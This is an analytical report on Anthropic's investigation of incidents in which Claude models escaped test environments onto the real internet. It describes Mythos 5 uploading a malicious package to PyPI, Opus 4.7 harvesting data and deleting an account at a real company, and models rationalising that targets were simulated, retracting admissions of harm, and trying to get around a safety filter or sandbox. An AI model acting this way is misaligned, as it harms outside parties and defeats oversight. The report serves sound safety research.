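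$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For example, 50 answers at each of 20 points make 1,000 in total, but with a correlation of 0.5 they are worth only about 39. Differences of a few percentage points are then impossible to distinguish from chance.

The promise of privacy had a larger effect. When the question came as a private note that operators wouldn't read, the share of answers acknowledging harm rose from 13% to 27%. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that the model holds back such concerns when it communicates with people. The promise may instead have hinted that a confession was expected, since people seldom offer secrecy otherwise. Investigators could test this by asking the same private question in a transcript where everything really is simulated. If admissions doubled there too, the wording alone could explain the effect.

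When the model admitted some chance of harm, usually as a hedge such as "10% chance", the investigators asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange at action 81, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the investigators challenged this figure, the model called it a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less.

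Anthropic argues that because such answers contradict each other, at least one can't be an honest report of the model's beliefs. This assumes that the model had one stable belief to report. It may instead have made a new estimate each time it was asked, and the second question gave it a reason to make a lower one. That would still be biased reasoning, since the challenge contained no new evidence about the target, but the model wouldn't have to be hiding anything.

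Another limitation of a follow-up question is that it lets the model reread everything and connect clues it hadn't connected before. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes this problem in the context of detecting when models think they are in a test. A model that says "yes, this could be real" at action 70 may have reached that conclusion only because somebody asked.

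### Making the internet look more real

If the model had been mistaken in good faith, clearer evidence that its environment was real should have made it more careful. The investigators tested this at action 58, when the model was exploring the services it could reach and hadn't yet done anything harmful, and at action 67, when it was about to commit to uploading the package. They changed the previous turn or added a new one to make the tool results look more real or more simulated, for example by including genuine or fake certificate details. They then let the model continue for five turns.

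When replays from action 67 included evidence of a real system, the share in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, in about 45% of replays whatever evidence it saw. At action 58, it did so in about 74% to 89% of replays across all conditions. In one replay, the model wrote that the package index looked real, or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

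Anthropic lists several weaknesses of this method. The edits can't perfectly reproduce the original environment, and in replays of several turns another Claude model makes up the tool results. The replays also start partway through the transcript, so the model may just continue earlier bad behaviour, though that risk is lower at action 58, which came before any harmful action. The results avoid a problem from the blackmail experiments, where models often ignored sentences that investigators had inserted into their reasoning. Here Anthropic edited the tool results instead, and the model's comments show that it noticed the edits.

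It is less clear how far the edits changed what the model believed. At the end of the replays, the investigators asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems. Across both points, it acknowledged this in 17% of replays with evidence of a real system, 10% with the original evidence and 3% with evidence of a simulation. The margins of error are wide, and those for the first two figures overlap. The model was apparently much more willing to mention that a target might be real than to acknowledge that its actions could have real effects. A model could also write "this may be real" in 90% of replays and still think the chance is only 5%.

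This limits one of Anthropic's conclusions, that the model's awareness of possible harm isn't enough to deter it. The replays support that conclusion when the model treats harm as a remote possibility, but they don't show what it would do if it thought real harm was likely.

Another version of the replay comes closer to testing that. The investigators added a line to the tool result saying that the server was a live host on the public internet, not a replica. The model then never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. That search would be harmless if the model could reliably tell a simulated service from a real one, but in the original run it had failed to do so for more than a thousand actions.

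The added line is artificial and works almost like an instruction, since real servers don't display messages saying they aren't replicas and the original run contained nothing like it. The result is still informative because a model that wanted to harm outsiders, or didn't care whether they were real, would have had little reason to stop, unless it took the odd message for a test of its restraint.

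Both kinds of replay could be explained by a model that continues as long as it thinks a simulation is more likely than not. Better certificates might raise its estimate that the target is real from 5% to 20%, while the explicit line raises it to nearly 100%, so only the explicit line stops it. If so, the model sincerely believes that it is probably in a simulation, and this belief affects what it does. But it is also reckless, because it accepts a 20% chance of attacking strangers.

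The transcript contains some evidence of this indifference. In five places, the model responded to signs of a real internet by noting that its next step would work whether the internet was real or simulated. At action 60, for instance, it noted that an outside service worked fully, "simulated or real", and moved on. All five remarks concerned practical questions, and the model made none of them while considering a harmful action. They show that it was willing to continue without settling whether the internet was real, but not that it would have knowingly harmed someone.

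### A reminder that loses its effect

Anthropic suspected that the model continued its course of action mainly because it had already begun. To test this, the investigators replayed transcripts from points close to harmful actions and inserted a user message limiting the scope to the systems named in the task.

| Position of the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| No reminder | 0% |
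| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Immediately before | 90% |

The investigators call this a "momentum effect" and suspect it also influenced how the model read new evidence. The effect of position is large, but most of the drop comes with the first turn. The smaller differences further back may be due to chance. All the percentages are consistent with as few as 20 replays per condition, and with samples that small, 55% can't be reliably distinguished from 40%.

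There are other possible explanations besides momentum. Models may give more weight to the most recent text, whatever it says, in which case three turns of unrelated material would weaken the reminder just as much. The replay itself may also contribute. If the turns after the reminder come from the original run, the transcript shows the model receiving the rule and then ignoring it, and the model may continue that pattern. To separate these possibilities, investigators could insert neutral turns after the reminder or let the model write new ones.

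The reminder also doesn't directly explain the original upload, because the prompt didn't specify which systems were in scope. Anthropic wrote in July that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept the model off the internet. The replays suggest that a single statement at the start of a long run might not be enough, although a rule in the original instructions may influence the model more than a message partway through the run.

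### Looking for doubts inside the model

All the tests so far use text the model reads or writes. The investigators also examined its activations, the long lists of numbers a model computes as it processes each token. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement of one of the tools they used for this, describes activations as encoding Claude's "thoughts".

The simpler tool, the template lens (T-lens), averages the activations that come just before a given word in a large collection of text, then measures how strongly a new activation resembles that average. If an activation strongly resembles the average for "perhaps", the model may be representing uncertainty even if it writes confidently. The tool's main weakness is that it scores only single words.

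The other tool is a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns an activation into a short written description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two modified copies of the model:

1. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in the place where it would normally receive a word, and writes a description of it.
2. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recreate the activation.
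3. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that help the reconstructor, and adjusts the reconstructor to make its copies more accurate.

If *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* the reconstruction and *h̄* the average activation, the quality of the reconstruction is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

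A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means the reconstructor does no better than always giving the average. The NLAs in the 2026 paper, which cover three Claude models, score 0.6 to 0.8. A description can score well without being true or even readable. To keep the descriptions in ordinary English, the researchers first train both copies on summaries of text written by Claude, then penalise the verbalizer if it moves too far from that style.

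Both tools found weak signs of hidden doubt in Mythos 5. When its reasoning described the environment as simulated, the T-lens found elevated signals for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The NLA produced a "this is real" signal for 44 of the 234 actions (19%) in which the reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated. Anthropic excluded cases where the surrounding text questioned whether the environment was simulated, because the NLA might only have been repeating that text.

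The investigators also applied the NLA to 2,430 follow-up answers in which the model called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. In 103 of these (4%), the NLA's descriptions repeatedly suggested rationalization, such as "building a justification for continuing". The investigators counted a signal only if it covered at least ten tokens in at least three of five NLA samples.

Anthropic gives an innocent interpretation of this last result. The model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated and would probably have continued with the task afterwards, so "Building a justification for continuing" may describe only the text it was writing.

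The other results also have innocent explanations. A model can be uncertain about which services a simulation offers without doubting that it is a simulation, and the T-lens wouldn't show the difference. The word "real" is ambiguous in the NLA description of a "real" Stripe payment page having loaded. It could mean that the page was live, or only that it had loaded properly instead of showing an error message. A model can also register that a page looks exactly like the real one while judging it to be a copy. The 19% is hard to interpret without knowing how often NLA descriptions include "this is real" when the environment is simulated.

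### How far to trust a description of an activation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked many of the NLA's claims about the text a model had just read. A substantial share were false, and that share stayed roughly constant during training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more often true. These checks covered only claims about the text. A claim that a model secretly doubts it is in a simulation is about the model's thinking, so nobody can check it against the transcript.

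Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem lies in the training goal. A description can contain enough information for the reconstructor to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. They imagine a description that says an activation responds to words like "sorry" and that the model has decided to soften bad news. If the reconstructor needs only the first claim, the second could be false without lowering the score.

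A related experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether a model could pick out the true description of an activation. The model chose the true description over descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent copy of the true description with one, two or four claims falsified, it chose correctly only 56% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This kind of error matters for Mythos 5 because two descriptions could differ only in whether they call the network real or simulated.

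More training has mixed effects. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that the standard training makes descriptions of Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models more useful for predicting behaviour, but also adds more unsupported details. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that scores on every test improved early in training, but long training could harm performance on some auditing tests. Bazzani and Mossing also developed changes that reduce false claims and make the method work better on long transcripts.

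NLAs have had some success in another kind of check. In one test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the descriptions suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to say "mouse", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activations. When the added difference was strong enough, the rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

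Investigators could try something similar with Mythos 5 by changing "real" to "simulated" in a description that says the network is real, then testing whether the resulting change in the activations makes the upload more likely. An effect would show that the activation influences the decision. But as Šekrst and Geld point out about a similar experiment, it wouldn't show whether the activation represents a belief or something else that affects the same choice.

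Anthropic regards the interpretability results as inconclusive on their own. Their agreement with the follow-up answers gives them some support, but the two kinds of evidence aren't fully independent. Part of the NLA analysis examined those same answers, so the rationalization it found may only describe their wording.

### Which explanation survives

The July explanation is at best incomplete. A sincere false belief could explain the original chain of thought, and the model's view of its environment mattered, since the explicit statement that the server was real stopped the upload. But the belief alone doesn't explain why the model acknowledged possible harm soon after choosing its plan and still went ahead, or why it acknowledged this less often as the evidence against a simulation grew.

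Deliberate deception has even less support. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and the model never tried to conceal its actions. The privacy result and the NLA descriptions are the best evidence of a gap between what the model said and what it believed, and both have innocent explanations.

Recklessness is the best-supported part of the September explanation because it doesn't depend on what the model believed. By action 82, the model had written that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack. It then took 1,799 more actions without systematically testing whether the internet was real. Even if it sincerely thought it was probably in a simulation, it should have checked, because the upload could have caused harm.

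The model's reasoning was probably biased, but the experiments don't fully distinguish bias from inertia. The model may have kept calling the internet simulated because that conclusion allowed it to continue, or because its own earlier text already said so many times. Investigators could test this by inserting the opposite conclusion, that the internet is real, early in the run and then showing the model evidence of a simulation. Inertia would be the better explanation if the model held on to that conclusion just as firmly, while quickly dropping it when it stood in the way of the task would clearly show a bias towards continuing.

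It is still unclear whether Mythos 5 sincerely believed its own statements. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. METR, the independent evaluator, is also investigating the incidents. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, METR has access to employees, who may share confidential information, and its initial eight-week agreement can be extended by the two sides. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic is separate from this investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

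## Opus 4.7 and an internal research model: similar incidents with different explanations

Mythos 5's upload was one of three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July. In the other two, Claude Opus 4.7 and an unreleased research model also failed to find the flag in their exercises, got onto the internet through a misconfiguration, and broke into a real company's systems. Replays suggested different explanations for the two incidents, even though one explanation could fit both models' actions. Further evidence that the target was real made little or no difference to Opus 4.7, but unambiguous evidence stopped the research model.

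### A real company with the right name

Opus 4.7 was given the task of finding the name of a particular user of an invented company's chat application. It attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions without success. It then looked for anything else that belonged to the company and found the online web application of a real business with almost the same name. Over about the next 150 actions, it downloaded all the users' email addresses, read their data, deleted an account and collected chat histories. The attack ended only when the application stopped responding.

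In three other runs of the same test, the model attacked the same business. According to Anthropic's July report, the model eventually wrote in all four runs that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of the four, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

The investigators interrupted the most aggressive of the four runs with follow-up questions. In 89% of its answers the model said that the company was real, and in 75% it said that it had permission to access the system. They also asked it to divide its confidence among three descriptions of the system. On average it gave 47% to a real company's system, used by arrangement with the organisers, 27% to a system built for the exercise, and 25% to the system of a real company with no connection to the exercise.

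The model's average estimate therefore implied a one-in-four chance that it was attacking strangers. Yet when the investigators replayed key moments, the model questioned in its reasoning who owned the site, or whether it had permission, in only 1.5% of reruns. The reasons it gave were that the site had the right name and was reachable from the exercise network. The second is a poor reason because the prompt had said there was no internet access, so reaching a public website should have suggested that something had gone wrong.

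When the investigators also asked who had granted permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it had no permission. In one published exchange, it first put the probability that it had permission at 95%. One question later, it said that it should have stopped as soon as it recognised a live system, and listed the account deletion among the things it shouldn't have done. Anthropic treats this as an acknowledgement that the model had overstepped. But the question was leading, because the investigators also asked what the model should do if it couldn't point to a specific grant of permission. The answers show that Opus 4.7 could work out that it lacked permission once asked, but they are weak evidence that it knew this during the attack.

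### Realism against permission

If the model attacked because it assumed it had permission, evidence that it lacked permission should have reduced the attacks, and further evidence that the company was real should not have. The investigators tested both predictions with three edits. The first inserted a public record of the domain's registration, showing that the business was years old. The second added a banner to the output of the company's system, stating that access was not permitted. The third put a more forceful prohibition in a message from the user.

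| Edit | Only read pages or data | Changed data, tried to bypass a login, or scanned | Any action against the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| Registration record | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| Banner denying access | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| Prohibition from the user | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages imply 48 replays of each version. This is an inference, but 47.9% is 23 out of 48, 20.8% is 10 and 2.1% is 1, and no smaller number fits them all (a multiple such as 96 would). On that assumption, the model acted against the company in 33 of 48 unedited replays and in 11 of 48 with the banner, a drop of about 46 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is

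$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.688 \times 0.312}{48} + \frac{0.229 \times 0.771}{48}} \approx 0.090$$

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 18 points, so the 95% interval for the drop runs from roughly 28 to 64 points. The size of the drop is uncertain, but chance is very unlikely to explain it.

This calculation relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of large samples approximately follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that such intervals are usually much too narrow for small tests of language models. The problem is mild here. Combining a separate Wilson interval for each rate, a method better suited to small samples, gives 26 to 61 points. The flaw is clearer in the last row of the table, where the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero for zero actions in 48 replays. That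 would mean the prohibition never fails, but the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

A larger uncertainty is where the replays began. If many of the 48 started from the same point, the true interval would be wider, as with the follow-up answers from Mythos 5. The baseline also depends on the starting point and on what counts as an attack. In separate one-turn replays that started when the model first discovered the company, about 83% went ahead, compared with 69% here.

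The registration record lowered the rate by 2 points, with a margin of about 19 either way, so it could have had a moderate effect in either direction. The banner clearly had a larger effect than the record. Anthropic had predicted that the record would have no effect, because the model already said the company was real.

Of the two edits that worked, the user's prohibition, like the invented rule against deleting audit logs on reports-2, reveals less about the original cause than the banner does. The banner came from the target, as it might on a real server, and contradicted the model's specific assumption. A model that didn't care about permission would have had little reason to stop. In the replays where Opus 4.7 continued despite the banner, it nearly always limited itself to reading, and only one of the 48 involved anything more aggressive.

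Even so, adding a banner doesn't directly test why the model made the assumption. Investigators could test this by removing the reasons the model gave, for example by renaming the real company so that it no longer matched the invented one. If attacks then became much rarer, the shared name would be part of the cause.

A few replays with a safety filter also support the permission explanation. The filter is a classifier from the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It checks each action before it runs and, if it blocks one, tells the agent why. The filter would have denied 55% of Opus 4.7's actions. After a block, the model generally left the real company alone and went back to gathering information, whereas Mythos 5 often tried to get around the block. This suggests that Opus 4.7 usually accepted a refusal. Its failure was attacking a system it believed was real without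 checking whether it was allowed to.

### A target that disappeared

The research model, which Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5, started with a legitimate target that it reached through a gateway. The target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, while the model was still working. When the model found that the machine was gone, around action 486, it searched for the machine and reached the internet.

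It then tested whether the internet was real, which Mythos 5 never did. After about 50,000 tokens, it concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the whole internet. Next it scanned the network addresses around its old target and assumed the machines it found were other competitors' targets. It tried to break into several and succeeded with one, where it downloaded files and installed a remote-control script. At action 1,238 it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking it.

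In July Anthropic considered this stop the best behaviour in the three incidents. The research model was the newest of the three models, and Anthropic thought the pattern was consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately, though it said it would need more tests to be confident. The stop was also one of Anthropic's reasons for "cautious optimism".

The replays made that optimism harder to justify. The investigators reran the model with the same history from the moment of the stop and let it continue for up to ten actions. It backed away in only 5.5% of the replays and carried on in the rest.

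### How one transcript can record a rare outcome

The July report had only the recorded stop, which looks the same whether its chance was 5.5% or 95%. The model's stated reason doesn't help, because a model that stops will usually give a sensible reason for stopping. The reason may have been the true cause of this particular stop, but that doesn't mean the model would usually respond to the company's name that way.

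There is a complication, which Anthropic points out. A model on a long task has many opportunities to stop. It may be unlikely to take any particular one but likely to take one eventually. Suppose the run continued in windows of ten actions, and the model had a 5.5% chance of stopping in each window, whatever had happened in the earlier ones. The chance that it would have stopped by the end of *k* windows would be

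$$P(\text{stop within } k \text{ windows}) = 1 - (1 - 0.055)^k$$

The model would have a 49% chance of stopping within 12 windows, or 120 actions. An operator would have to wait 53 windows, or about 530 actions, for that chance to reach 95%, and the model could do a great deal of damage in that time.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, however. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes an agent's run as one growing sequence in which every response depends on all earlier messages, including the agent's own. If the research model wrote in one window that the company was just another competitor's target, that sentence would be in its input in every later window. In the Mythos 5 replays, a reminder about scope lost much of its effect after the model had worked for a few more turns, and Anthropic saw the same pattern in this incident and in the Opus 4.7 incident.

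If continuations differ in a lasting way, the formula for independent windows overstates the chance that the model eventually stops. Suppose, for example, that in half of all continuations the model explains away the company's name at once and never stops, while in the other half it has an 11% chance of stopping in each window. The average for the first window is still 5.5%, but the chance of a stop within 12 windows is only about 38%, and it can never exceed 50% however long the run continues.

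The error could also be in the opposite direction. If the model kept finding pages and customer records that named the same company, its chance of stopping might rise from one window to the next. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the decisions are largely independent or closely linked, and a replay of ten actions can't show which.

Longer replays from several points could. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) describes a method that resumes recorded runs from successive steps, with new random seeds, to estimate the agent's chance of success from each step. Tracing one run this way takes 331 continuations on average. Detecting rare outcomes would take more, because even 24 continuations from one point would miss an outcome with a 5.5% chance about a quarter of the time.

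The method also requires the exact state of the agent's environment at each step. Its agents ran without a network, which makes this feasible. Nobody can rewind a real company's servers, so in Anthropic's longer replays another Claude model simulated the tool results. Over a hundred or more actions, the simulated company could differ a lot from the real one and might seem less realistic to the model under test.

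### Edits that moved the rate to 0% and 100%

The investigators next looked for what the rare stop depended on. In some replays they changed details of the company to make it look fictitious, and in others they wrote the opening of the model's reasoning themselves.

| Edit at the point of the stop | Replays in which the model backed away |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company made to look fictitious | 0% |
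| Reasoning opens with a neutral sentence | 14% |
| Reasoning opens by stating that the internet is simulated | 0% |
| Reasoning opens by stating that the situation is real | 100% |

The drop from 5.5% to 0% is harder to interpret than the rise to 100%. The smallest sample that gives 5.5% is 3 stops in 55 replays. If each version had 55 replays and the edit had no effect, all three stops would fall in the unedited group about one time in eight. If each version had 200 replays and there were 11 stops in total, all 11 would fall in the unedited group by chance less than one time in 2,000.

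The model backed away 14% of the time with the neutral sentence and 5.5% of the time with no edit, though the difference may be due to chance. The neutral sentence is the fairest baseline for the statement that the situation is real, because it controls for the effect of making an edit. Against that baseline, the statement still had an effect of 86 points. Unlike many of the handwritten sentences in the blackmail experiments, it clearly influenced what the model did next.

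It also gave the model the conclusion directly. The result therefore shows that the model stops if its reasoning starts from the right belief, but not what evidence would lead it to that belief. Another set of replays returned to the period when the model was testing the internet and showed it only unambiguous evidence that its surroundings were real. The model interpreted the evidence correctly and never tried to attack the real targets, but it always started looking for other targets that might be simulated. The belief changed which systems it was willing to attack, but it still tried to finish the task.

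This distinguishes the research model from Opus 4.7, which knew its target was real and attacked anyway. It also supports the July explanation more strongly here than in the other two incidents, because the attack does seem to have required a false belief about the target. It is still unclear whether the model came to that belief honestly.

### How the research model reached the wrong conclusion

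Some of the evidence did suggest a simulation. For example, a well-known public storage folder was missing, and one reply arrived in 0.155 seconds, which the model considered far too fast for a real connection through its relay. Other evidence suggested that the environment was real, such as a security certificate that exactly matched the genuine one.

Separate instances of the model, shown each piece of evidence on its own, judged that 66% of it indicated the real internet. In its original reasoning, the model had classed 31% as indicating the real internet, 38% as indicating a simulation and 24% as ambiguous. As with Mythos 5, part of the gap may reflect reasonable trust in the prompt. The gap is much smaller than Mythos 5's, although Anthropic notes that this analysis covers only the period when the research model was actively debating the question.

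When the investigators replayed this period, the model concluded in 75% of the replays that the internet was simulated. So in the original transcript, the model's misjudgment about the internet was typical, but its stopping was rare. An investigator couldn't have learned this from the transcript alone.

When the investigators asked the model after this period whether it had been biased, it agreed at least partly in every answer and fully in 60%. In 28%, it also reversed its conclusion and said the environment was real. But the investigators had told the model that it treated signs of a simulation as decisive and explained away signs of reality, then asked whether that was biased. A model inclined to agree with people would say yes. The 28% are more informative because in those answers the model went beyond what the question asked.

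In another follow-up question, Anthropic asked the model to suppose it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers the model said it would not proceed, but in 210 of those it continued the task anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing its plans. This isn't necessarily a contradiction, because the question was hypothetical and the model may not have accepted its premise. Natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in words, gave stable signs of rationalization in 10 of the 210. Anthropic found no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and chose to stop. If that comparison included only the 15 remaining answers to this question, there would be about an even chance of finding none at the same rate.

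### Offering a way to end the task

The research model kept searching for a target even when it knew the internet was real, possibly because it saw no alternative. The investigators edited its instructions to say that it could end the task with a command if a failure in the environment had made the task impossible. It would have to give a valid justification but would not be penalized.

When Anthropic replayed the transcript from the point where the model discovered that the target was down, the model took this option within four turns every time. When the replays started from the later period of doubt about the internet, it did so within ten turns 40% of the time. Anthropic infers that the model was at least somewhat hesitant to engage systems that might be real.

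The 100% figure doesn't show that the model was willing to quit to protect real systems, because its only problem at that point was a missing machine. The 40% figure is more relevant, but some of those replays may also have ended because the task looked impossible. The edit also combined a command, a promise of no penalty and a strong hint that the environment might be broken. Replays with each part on its own would show which one mattered. If the hint alone were enough, a prompt that acknowledged possible faults might help even without a special command.

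Test designers can use this result without knowing which part caused it. Offering the model an exit at the start would probably have prevented this attack, and it seems to work better early in a run than after the model has spent a long time looking for a way around the problem.

### An early Opus 4.6 that tried to quit

In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it an IP address that conflicted with another machine's. The model recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to abort it, but the abort command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test software. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run.

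In between, it looked for other ways to reach the target, found a route to the internet and got into a machine belonging to an outside organisation. A file there contained a password that gave it administrator access. It collected more credentials, changed settings to make the system easier to access, and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model used up its token allowance.

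Anthropic has made only a limited assessment of this incident, based on the model's reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions. In its reasoning, the model never called the environment simulated or questioned whether it had permission. It described the systems it was attacking as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages. In about 1% of the passages, all close together, it raised the possibility that the systems belonged to an unrelated party. When questioned, the model always said it had permission, and 79% of the time it also said the systems had been built for the exercise.

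| Model | Stated belief about the target | Edit that changed the behaviour | Best-supported explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | A notice denying access | It assumed permission without checking |
| Internal research model | Part of a simulated internet | A statement that the situation was real, or a way to end the task | It read the evidence with a bias towards continuing |
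| Early Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | None reported | Provisionally, it assumed permission after failing to quit |

Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than about the others, largely because of the attempts to abort. The broken command was certainly one of the causes. This is clear without a replay, because a working command would have ended the run before the attack. The fault explains why the run continued, but not why the model broke into someone else's computer when it could have reported the problem and waited, or kept to the machines in its exercise. The model's stated belief resembles that of Opus 4.7, so a natural next experiment would be to show it the same banner denying access. If it carried on as before, the assumption of permission would explain this incident much less well than the one involving Opus 4.7.

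## From one transcript to a general tendency and its cause in training

The replays above explain what influenced three models at particular points in their transcripts. They don't show how Mythos 5 would behave on a new task, whether other models share its faults, or what in training produced them. Anthropic's September assessment also examined these questions, using the incident transcripts, new scenarios and the company's training records.

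### Continuing another model's transcript

Anthropic cut each of the three transcripts just before a harmful step and had nine models write the next turn. The table shows the approximate share of reruns in which the model did not take that step, with values read from a chart.

| Model writing the next turn | Mythos 5's transcript | Research model's transcript | Opus 4.7's transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
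| The model that produced the transcript | 23% | near 0% | 17% |
| Opus 4.8 | 80% | about 25% | about 48% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | near 0% | about 48% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 85% | 75% | 82% |

Mythos 5.1 held back most consistently. Opus 5 never continued with the package upload, but it joined the research model's attack almost every time. The older Opus 4.6 held back in about 85% of the reruns of that attack. The investigators also ran replays from the point where the research model had recognised a real company and stopped. Given up to ten actions from there, even Mythos 5.1 backed away in only about 14% of replays, and most models never did.

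The models behind the incidents did worst, or close to worst, on their own transcripts, but this comparison is biased against them. Anthropic studied these transcripts because something had gone wrong in them, so each contains events that had already led its own model astray. Nobody searched for events that would do the same to Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. It is fairer to compare two models that both inherited the transcript from another model.

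Anthropic acknowledges that inheriting a transcript can skew the result. When Opus 5 takes over at action 67, it reads 66 actions it didn't choose. It might never have reached that point by itself, or it might continue only because the attack is already under way. The replay could also understate the model's tendency to attack. In the blackmail experiments, models often ignored text they wouldn't have written themselves, and a model that finds the earlier reasoning strange may stop for that reason. A model that declines to act for one turn also hasn't necessarily given up the attack.

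The investigators then asked each model whether the reasoning in the transcript was biased. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 nearly always agreed that it was. Mythos 5 agreed in only about 23% of its answers about its own transcript and about 37% of its answers about the research model's transcript. Favoring its own text might explain part of the first figure, but not all of it, because the second figure is also low.

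### New scenarios run by an auditor

Anthropic tested behaviour from the beginning of a task with an automated auditor, a language model that sets up a situation, writes the tool results and other people's messages, and adapts them as the tested model responds. In one scenario, a capture-the-flag exercise could be solved only by going outside its stated scope. The investigators counted runs with at least one severely harmful act, such as faking an identity, planting a backdoored package or breaking into someone else's system. In another scenario, ordinary programming and data tasks couldn't be completed without probing or breaking the sandbox.

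| Model | Severely harmful act in the exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 clearly did worst in the exercise. With 150 runs per model, the margins of error are about 6 to 8 points, so Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 can't be told apart. Both did far better than Mythos 5 but no better than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which suggests one unusually bad model more than steady progress. In the sandbox, by contrast, newer models generally did better and Mythos 5 was not the worst, although Anthropic writes that it performed worst in all the replications.

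The auditor inflates these rates because it is trying to produce failures. If one approach doesn't work, it can try another, so small chances add up over a run, as in the calculation of how soon the research model would stop. Suppose the auditor gives a model eight independent opportunities for harm. If the model has a 5% chance of taking each one, it would fail in about 34% of runs. With a 19% chance, it would fail in about 81%. These invented figures roughly reproduce the results for Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5. In this example, the auditor makes both models look worse but shrinks the ratio between their rates from nearly four to one to about 2.4 to one.

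A second difficulty is that the statement "this is simulated" is true in the auditor's scenario, whereas in the original incident it was false and most of the evidence contradicted it. In every run with a severely harmful act, the model had called something in the scenario fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of these runs. In the other 24%, it accepted the machines as real but took the people for bots or actors, which they were. The model may have noticed a real clue, such as messages that read as if a language model had written them. If so, the harmful act shows that the model treats a simulation as permission to do harm, but not that it used biased reasoning to conclude that the scenario was simulated.

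A model that called everything simulated would be right in every test of this kind but wrong on the real internet. Investigators could detect this by showing models matched records from real and simulated systems and checking whether the models' answers differ.

The models caused harm only in runs where they described something as fake. The rate of harm is therefore the share of runs in which a model did so, multiplied by the share of those runs in which it caused harm. Mythos 5's rate was 82%, so both of its shares must be at least 82%. Anthropic reports that both were lower for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models therefore did better partly because they were less willing to do harm even when they believed they were in a simulation.

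The absolute rates depend heavily on the test. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the auditor's sandbox. In a different test, with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 21% of scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mythos 5 did so in 39% and the newer Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21%) of a UK AI Security Institute exercise with real internet access.

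### What one striking transcript implies for deployment

How often an agent will misbehave in deployment depends on how often it meets each kind of situation *s*, as well as on what it does there:

$$P(\text{act}) = \sum_s P(s)\,P(\text{act}\mid s)$$

Simulated tests estimate only the last term, and only for the situations that investigators thought of. Suppose a model does harm 30% of the time when given an impossible task with unclear permission. If one session in a million contains such a task, the model would do harm about three times in ten million sessions. If one in a thousand does, it would do harm about 3,000 times. Anthropic doesn't know how common these conditions are, though it considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Usage analysis with a system like Clio might help estimate how common they are, if a model can recognise such tasks from short summaries.

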